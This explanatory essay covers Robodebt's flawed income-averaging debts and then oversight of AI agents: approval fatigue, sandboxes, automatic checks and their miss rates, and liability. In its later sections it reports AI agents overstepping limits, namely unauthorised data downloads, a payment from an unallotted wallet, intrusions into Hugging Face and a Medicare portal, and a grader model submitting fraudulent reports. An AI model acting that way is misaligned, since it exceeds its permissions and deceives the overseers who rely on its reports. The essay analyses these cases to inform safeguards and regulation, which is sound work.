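1. The computer compared the two sets of figures and asked the recipient to explain any mismatch online.
2. If the recipient did not answer, did not explain the difference or agreed with the employer's figure, the system divided that figure evenly over the fortnights of a period, often the period of employment that the employer had given.
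3. Where the average for a fortnight was higher than the recipient could earn without losing benefit, the system treated the difference as an overpayment and raised a debt.

Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then loses her job and draws benefits for 13 fortnights, correctly declaring no income. If her employer's record of the A$13,000 she earned covers the whole year, the system divides the total by 26 and assigns A$500 to every fortnight, including those when she had no job.

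In a simplified example, a benefit of A$550 a fortnight falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150, so a fortnightly income of A$500 would reduce it by A$175. Over 13 fortnights, the system calculates an overpayment of A$2,275 and adds a 10 per cent penalty, billing the recipient A$2,502.50 when she owes nothing.

| Recipient | Real overpayment | Debt after averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Works half the year, draws benefits in the other half, declares everything correctly | A$0 | A$2,275 |
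| Draws benefits all year, earns A$500 every fortnight, declares none of it | A$4,550 | A$4,550 |
| Draws benefits all year, earns A$1,500 in each of two fortnights, declares neither | A$1,100 | A$0 |

Averaging gives the right answer for the second recipient because the income never changes. It produces a debt for the first recipient, who was honest, and none for the third, who was not. The first recipient would have had no debt if her employer had recorded the dates of the job correctly, so the result could depend on how carefully a former employer had filled in a form.

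Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher who reported to the inquiry, writes in *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* (The Conversation) that people without standard full-time hours are unlikely to have steady earnings. Averaging is a particular problem for students, because the Australian tax year and academic year do not coincide. A student who finishes a course in December and starts work in January earns most of the tax year's income after the benefits have stopped.

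Robodebt applied a fixed rule rather than AI. Any engineer could have reproduced the rule exactly, and it gave the woman in the example the same wrong debt every time. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the inquiry's description of the system as "extremely rigid". A repeatable test is a good reason to trust a rule only if somebody also checks that the results are correct.

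### The shifted burden of proof

Before 2015, an officer had to establish that a debt existed. Robodebt required recipients to show that they did not owe the money, for periods up to five years earlier, though nobody had told them to keep their payslips that long. If they could not, the system could add a penalty, which by law required evidence that they had failed to report a change in income.

Robodebt in effect treated silence as confirmation. But a person might not answer because a letter went to an old address, they were ill, or their employer had closed. The EU's planned payment rules would not let a bank treat a customer's silence as approval of a payment, and the people Robodebt affected were often poorer than the average bank customer.

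Collection was also largely automatic. Current recipients had 28 days to agree a repayment plan before the department deducted money from their benefits. The department could also take former recipients' tax refunds, using notices that were mostly generated by computer. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the inquiry's finding that in the online phase there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating and notifying debts. A staff member told a journalist in January 2017 that officers were not allowed to check the results against evidence people had already supplied.

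### What the Royal Commission found

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, concluded that the scheme's use of averaging was neither accurate nor lawful. The department had strong evidence of this before the launch. If the results of its 2015 pilot held at full scale, 60 per cent of interventions would produce debts that were probably wrong.

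Lawyers in another department had warned in 2014 that averaging might not comply with social security law. The proposal ministers approved in March 2015 did not mention averaging and stated that income would be assessed as before. Officials withheld critical information from the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies and who examined the scheme in 2017 and found it consistent with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found serious corrupt conduct by two officials, one of whom had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It cleared four other people and found too little admissible evidence to refer anyone for prosecution.

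Adding staff did not solve the problem. The department changed the process in early 2017, and BTW Media notes that later versions involved more people. Yet the department carried out about 929,000 of its 1.15 million reviews, roughly four in five, after that change, according to figures in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023). An officer who averages the woman's income by hand also gets A$2,275. Before 2015, officers prevented such errors mainly by asking employers for the facts.

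Appeals did not stop the scheme either. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that a tribunal rejected averaging in numerous individual cases. Each ruling helped the person who had appealed, but the department kept applying the rule to everyone else. The Royal Commission recommended that the tribunal's successor publish important first-level rulings, so that one recipient's success could help others.

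The department stopped raising debts solely from averaged income in November 2019, after the government's lawyers advised that parts of the process were unlawful.

### Who paid

A Senate committee's final report, *Accountability and justice*, estimated that the scheme had raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each. The department had pursued about 381,000 of these people for almost A$752 million. The Royal Commission knew of people who died by suicide after the scheme raised alleged debts against them.

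The government refunded A$746 million and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. It settled a class action in 2020 and paid about A$112 million in compensation in 2022, an average of A$280 each for about 400,000 people. That hardly made up for the harm to someone who had gone without part of their benefits for years.

The claimants appealed after the inquiry uncovered new evidence. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, which would be the largest class action payout in Australian history, according to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt*. The Federal Court approved the settlement on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The money would come to about A$1,200 each if shared among 400,000 people, but only those who registered in time will be paid. People who ask for an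 individual assessment will have to wait until at least mid-2028.

The state has therefore covered much of the financial loss, unlike Cigna or most online platforms. But recipients bore it for years first, and taxpayers rather than the scheme's designers now pay the compensation.

### What the German conditions would have caught

The debt could formally have met both conditions of section 35a. BTW Media notes that Australian law already allowed computers to make such decisions, and a formula fixed the benefit for each fortnight, so calculating an overpayment involved no discretion. It is less clear that the penalty met the conditions, because someone had to judge whether the recipient had broken a duty to report. A lawyer applying the test to the debt would have found a problem only by also asking where the A$500 came from.

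Under the social code, a German benefits office must consider whether there is a reason for an official to handle the case. The department would have found that question much harder to avoid, because an unexplained mismatch between two official records is an obvious reason to look at a file. It would have had to argue that hundreds of thousands of such mismatches gave no reason to do so.

German authorities that automate decisions must also consider relevant facts that a person has supplied and the automatic procedure would miss. A bill in the state parliament of Baden-Württemberg copied this duty along with section 35a. The duty would have protected the woman if she had sent in payslips or a letter from her employer when she claimed benefits, but it does less for someone who never sent anything.

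Under the tax code's conditions, officials would have discovered the error rate quickly. If 60 per cent of cases led to a wrong debt, officials who checked ten random files against payslips would have had about a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding no error. An officer with the power to select a case for review could have phoned the woman's employer.

Robodebt's pilot gave the department much the same information as a random sample would have, but the department went ahead anyway. The tax code sets neither a limit on errors nor a consequence for exceeding it. EU payment law sets both for fraud, by making a bank stop using its exemption after two quarters above the limit. A similar rule suspending all new debts if more than, say, 2 per cent of sampled debts proved wrong would have stopped Robodebt during the pilot, provided that someone outside the department received the results.

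German tax authorities regularly check whether their system meets its objectives. The same kind of review might have made matters worse in Australia, where senior managers measured success by completed reviews and savings. The Australian system did very well in 2016 by that measure, which counted every wrong debt that a recipient paid as money saved.

A better rule would have been to raise a debt only when the recipient's actual pay for each fortnight was known. If employers reported pay by the fortnight, a program could apply that rule without an official and decide the woman's case correctly. If the records were missing, someone would have to ask for them.

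### What has changed since

In April 2026, Section 35a was still the single sentence that took effect in January 2017. Australia had more to change, and its Royal Commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, with a clear route to review, plain-language explanations and published business rules and algorithms. It also recommended a body with the power to audit such systems. Publishing the rule would have helped, because anyone who had worked for part of a year could have spotted the mistake in step two.

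In November 2023 the government accepted the recommendations, some only in principle, and promised the framework. An opinion column in The New Daily (April 2026) complained that neither the framework nor the audit body existed. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, the law scholar Terry Carney is more positive about the reforms made so far. He thinks they protect individual rights better, but finds that they do little about the structural causes of such failures.

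The New Daily's column also describes a newer government system in which a person who seeks a review can get only a fresh assessment, after which the computer decides again. That may be enough to fix an error in the data, but a faulty rule will produce the same result.

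## AI agents that act on a user's behalf

A user gives an AI agent a goal, such as booking a trip or fixing software, and a language model decides which websites to open, which files to change and which messages to send. Nobody can list those steps in advance, whereas Robodebt's program applied one rule, and anyone who knew it could have predicted the result in a given case. Because agents' steps were unpredictable, developers at first made them ask the user before acting.

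OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, launched personal agents called Dots in September 2026. Each Dot works on its own virtual computer in the cloud. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI announces ChatGPT Dots* describes this computer as separate from the user's machine unless the user connects the two. A Dot can also look for work unprompted. In an example in Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*, one found that a tester had forgotten to bill a publication, prepared the invoice, and sent it after the tester approved.

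Coding agents, such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer. By May 2026, a quarter of the individual Codex users sampled for OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* had made at least one request that the company estimated would take a person more than eight hours.

### Why asking before every step breaks down

In OpenAI's illustrative breakdown of 10,000 actions by Codex, 9,280 stayed inside a restricted environment and 720 needed to go beyond it. If a user took ten seconds over each request, approving the 720 would take two hours, and approving all 10,000 would take nearly 28 hours. The agent would also have to wait whenever it needed approval while the user was away.

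Users who stay at the screen approve so many requests that they soon stop reading them closely, a problem Anthropic calls *approval fatigue*. Claude Code used to ask by default before it ran a command or changed a file, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 per cent of these prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97 per cent.

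A high approval rate does not prove that users are fatigued, since most commands are harmless and a careful bank clerk may also agree with a score 98 times out of 100. But the same users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code proposed before starting work. Plans come up less often than prompts and describe a whole approach rather than a single command. Some users probably rejected plans because they wanted a different design, so the 39 per cent does not measure how often they caught a danger.

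Anthropic hired 1,053 people for a coding study to test whether they paid attention to permission prompts. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

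Anthropic's automatic check, a second AI model that reviews the agent's actions, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. The testers blocked only six that the check had let through, so using both would have blocked 943. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing at risk, so people guarding their own files may do better. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions. Still, its testers would have needed to be several times more attentive to match the software.

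### How users change with experience

In an earlier Anthropic study of ordinary use, reposted by The Greek Courier as *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let Claude Code run without any approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, as The Decoder reports. The share passed 40 per cent among people with about 750 sessions, according to Blockchain News. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users.

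The two trends are consistent, because users who have switched off the approval prompts can no longer refuse an action beforehand and have to interrupt instead. With experience, users are moving from prior approval to live monitoring. The figures do not measure how closely they watch during the other 91 per cent of turns, and live monitoring is of little use against a command that deletes a folder in a fraction of a second. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been more confident from the start.

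Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The drop alone doesn't show whether the agent made fewer mistakes or staff looked less closely.

### What replaces the prompts

Developers now combine four measures, which protect the user in different ways.

| Measure | What it provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted environment | The agent cannot reach files or networks outside a boundary | Damage inside the boundary |
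| Permission list | Listed commands always run, or never run | Commands that a broad entry lets through |
| Automatic check | A review of each remaining action, however long the session | The dangerous actions that the check misses |
| Log | A record for later review | Prevents nothing by itself |

The *restricted environment*, or sandbox, comes closest to the hard limits on trading orders. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that Codex has no network access by default, and that the computer's operating system typically confines it to the project folder. The operating system enforces this boundary regardless of the model's output. But users can remove the boundary, whereas a trader cannot remove a proper hard limit. The agent can also still damage files inside the folder, such as a book chapter it was not asked to edit.

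A *permission list* is exact and easy to test, but its quality depends on the person who writes it. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written their own rule allowing commands, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Anthropic also found that a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts switched off, and the prompts had driven many users to remove the protection they were meant to provide.

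The *automatic check* covers what the first two measures do not. In Claude Code, the agent may read files without a check because reading changes nothing. It may also edit files inside the project without one because programmers keep earlier versions and can restore them. The check reviews most other actions, including commands and web requests. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive explanation cannot influence it.

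OpenAI's equivalent, Auto-review, reviews only requests to leave the restricted environment. Of the 720 requests in OpenAI's breakdown, it approved 713 and denied seven, and after three of the denials the agent stopped to ask the user. OpenAI states that Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often with Auto-review. OpenAI's *Auto-review* advises customers to change the environment's boundary if they send too many routine actions to the reviewer.

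In both products, the agent first gets the refusal and looks for a safer route, so not every risky action goes straight to the user. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If nobody is at the screen, the session ends. This trigger counts only blocked actions, so one disastrous change that the check wrongly allows does not set it off.

Dots have built-in rules about when to ask the user, and users can add their own. When Dots do research in the background, they use tools that can read but not send, change or control anything. The built-in rules are weaker when they depend on the model to judge whether an action is important. In February 2025 Operator, an earlier OpenAI agent, bought eggs without asking, although OpenAI required it to get confirmation for purchases. OpenAI told the columnist whose account appeared in the NZ Herald that Operator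 had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards.

ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI introduced for Dots in the United States in November, requires the user to confirm purchases. According to The Geek's *OpenAI запустила кошелёк для покупок с ИИ-агентами*, the user checks the goods, the total and the card, then confirms with a security check such as a fingerprint. The card network issues the payment token only after this confirmation. A signed payment mandate would instead let the agent buy alone.

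Logs let people review an agent's actions later, and the AI Act will require them for high-risk systems. OpenAI keeps detailed records of its own coding agents' actions, according to its account of its internal controls. It also runs automatic monitoring for customers. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* warns that automatic monitoring can miss problems or flag legitimate activity, and still advises human approval for consequential actions.

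### What the automatic check misses

Anthropic tested its check on 10,000 real actions by its staff's agents and on 52 actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. A quick first stage blocked 8.5 per cent of the 10,000. A slower second stage reviewed the blocked actions and cut that share to 0.4 per cent, but raised the share of overreaching actions that got through from 6.6 to 17 per cent. The 17 per cent is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could be anywhere between about 9 and 30 per cent.

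Suppose that 10 of 10,000 actions are dangerous. The full check would stop about eight of them and block about 40 harmless actions. The first stage alone would stop about nine and block about 850 harmless ones. Reviewers as inattentive as the paid testers would stop one. Most of the full check's blocks would be mistaken, as with a platform's classifier for rare illegal posts. But the agent can usually recover from a mistaken block with one more attempt, whereas a platform's mistake means that someone loses a post.

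In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check correctly classified the action as dangerous but misjudged whether the user had consented. In one example, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old versions of a program). The agent prepared to delete the shared copies on the server, but the user may have meant only those on their own computer. A rule that specifies which commands destroy data cannot settle what this user meant. Asking the user can settle it, provided such questions are rare enough that the user reads them.

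Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety software had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the automatic check. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose the mode themselves and may have kept manual approval for riskier work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, and calls the check "not a drop-in replacement" for careful review of these changes.

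### Settings and standards

All of these measures are product settings that the company making the product can change. Anthropic announced on 7 August 2026 that the automatic check would become the default for most subscribers' new coding sessions, and the change took effect a week later. In December OpenAI made Dots less likely to ask for permission that the user has already given, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants to Connect Dots AI Agent to New Users* (2026). Both changes may well be improvements, but no outsider voted on them. A user who has heard that a Dot checks before "important actions" also cannot look up which actions those are.

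The companies also measure their checks on their own test cases, so a buyer cannot compare Anthropic's 17 per cent with any figure from OpenAI. A technical standard could set common test cases, a common way to count misses and wrongful blocks, and a log format. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can choose how much autonomy an agent has, rather than assume it rises with ability. If so, a standard could also tie an agent's level of autonomy to its test results.

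The standards that agents already use deal mainly with communication. AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* lists two for an earlier OpenAI agent. RFC 9421 is an internet standard for signing web requests, which lets a website verify that a request comes from OpenAI's agent. The Model Context Protocol is a common way to connect agents to outside tools. Neither can show whether the user wanted the agent to do what it did.

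The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose AI guidance is voluntary, opened an initiative on standards for agents in early 2026. It also consulted on how to secure agents, verify their identity and record what they are allowed to do. These consultations come before any requirements are drafted, so inspectors cannot use them to test agents. If NIST took as long as the European bodies took over EN 18286, from the first request to legal effect, it would finish a standard in mid-2029. The European draft on human oversight is further along, but the AI Act's duties depend on what a system is for, and an agent that books restaurants is not in a high-risk area.

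### The incidents OpenAI disclosed

By mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its models acted without authorisation or against instructions. Most dated from May or June. The company had generally discovered or disclosed them months later (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). In one case, an internal model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission. In another, a model under test made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it.

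In the payment case, the model's written reasoning included doubts about whether it had permission. The payment happened on 26 June and OpenAI discovered it in September, so the log was of little use for months, like the 97 emails that Knight Capital's staff did not read. In the most recent of the 19 cases, on 6 October, a model that OpenAI uses to grade other models tried to submit fraudulent reports of its findings. Replacing human reviewers with a second model therefore means accounting for that model's faults too.

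These cases are weak evidence of how often a customer's Dot oversteps. Most arose while OpenAI was developing and testing its models, and the company cautions that they do not show how frequent such behaviour is (Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI also withheld a newer model in September because, according to a safety executive, it "didn't quite meet the bar of staying within scope and authorization" (CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*). So people still decide whether to release a model, even where nobody approves its individual actions.

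Outsiders found some incidents before the developer did. *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour* (Martin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that OpenAI learned of it weeks later from Hugging Face. In a statement in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI acknowledged that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting such behaviour. It adopted its own reporting framework in September. An analyst quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* called the framework a step in the right direction, but internal and voluntary.

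### The Medicare portal and the late warning

In June an internal OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, while researching medical spending in the country. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public products. IT Pro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the agent viewed aggregate statistics and internal file names that were not public, but no personal data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates from documents that the government released to parliament.

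| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has the incident on record | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public mailbox at Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Agency staff confirm the weakness in the portal | 88 |
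| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

OpenAI did not tell the agency for 83 days that its portal had a weakness, which anyone else could have found in the meantime. The home affairs minister estimates that attackers now exploit a newly detected weakness within about ten hours. The harm was small this time, but regulators depended on OpenAI to notice and report the breach. OpenAI attributed the delay after August to "validating and investigating the facts".

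A reporting deadline would have removed only part of the delay. The GDPR gives firms 72 hours after learning of a personal data breach to notify the authorities. The same deadline, counted from 12 August, would have brought the email forward by 26 days. The first 54 days passed before OpenAI had the incident on record, so a regulator would also need a rule on how soon developers must check what their agents have done. By comparison, securities firms in the EU must get alerts to their staff within five seconds.

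Australia decided on 10 November to make AI breach reporting compulsory and to set up an AI regulator, with legislation planned for 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic had told parliament they would welcome a duty to report, and acknowledged that notification was currently at their discretion, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The government also promised national AI standards by the end of 2026 that would specify how to notify, though it was still unclear how long the reporting period would be.

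### Who is liable when an agent goes too far

OpenAI will probably face no penalty for its agent's intrusion into the Medicare portal. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent broke no current law, and that the federal police had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Australian law prohibits computer intrusion, but such offences normally require a person who meant to intrude, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have meant to. The government is therefore considering an offence of failing to prevent such intrusions. A court would then have to decide which precautions are enough, and a recognised standard could help it do so.

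Ordinary users are more likely to face disputes about money or lost data. In one case from Anthropic's records, a user told an agent to "cancel my job" on a shared computer, and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to somebody else. A colleague who lost two days' work that way would turn first to the user or their employer. The contract would determine whether either could recover the cost from the developer, and software companies often limit their liability, as Doctronic did.

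Purchases are hard to undo as well. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly all US states have adopted, software agents can form a contract even if no person was aware of what they did. A shop can therefore argue that the agent's order binds the user, and the shop has no way of knowing what the user's instructions were.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, shifts some of the loss to developers. It treats software as a product, so an injured person has to prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the developer was careless. Damage includes the destruction of private data, so a family could claim if a defective agent deleted its photo archive. A freelancer who lost client files could not use the directive, nor could someone whose only loss was overpaying for a hotel.

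Approval prompts also create evidence. If a user approved the command that deleted the files, the developer can point to the click and to its own advice to review high-stakes changes. But in Anthropic's experiment, 910 of 1,053 people approved a clearly dangerous command, so the click would show little more than that the user did what most participants did.
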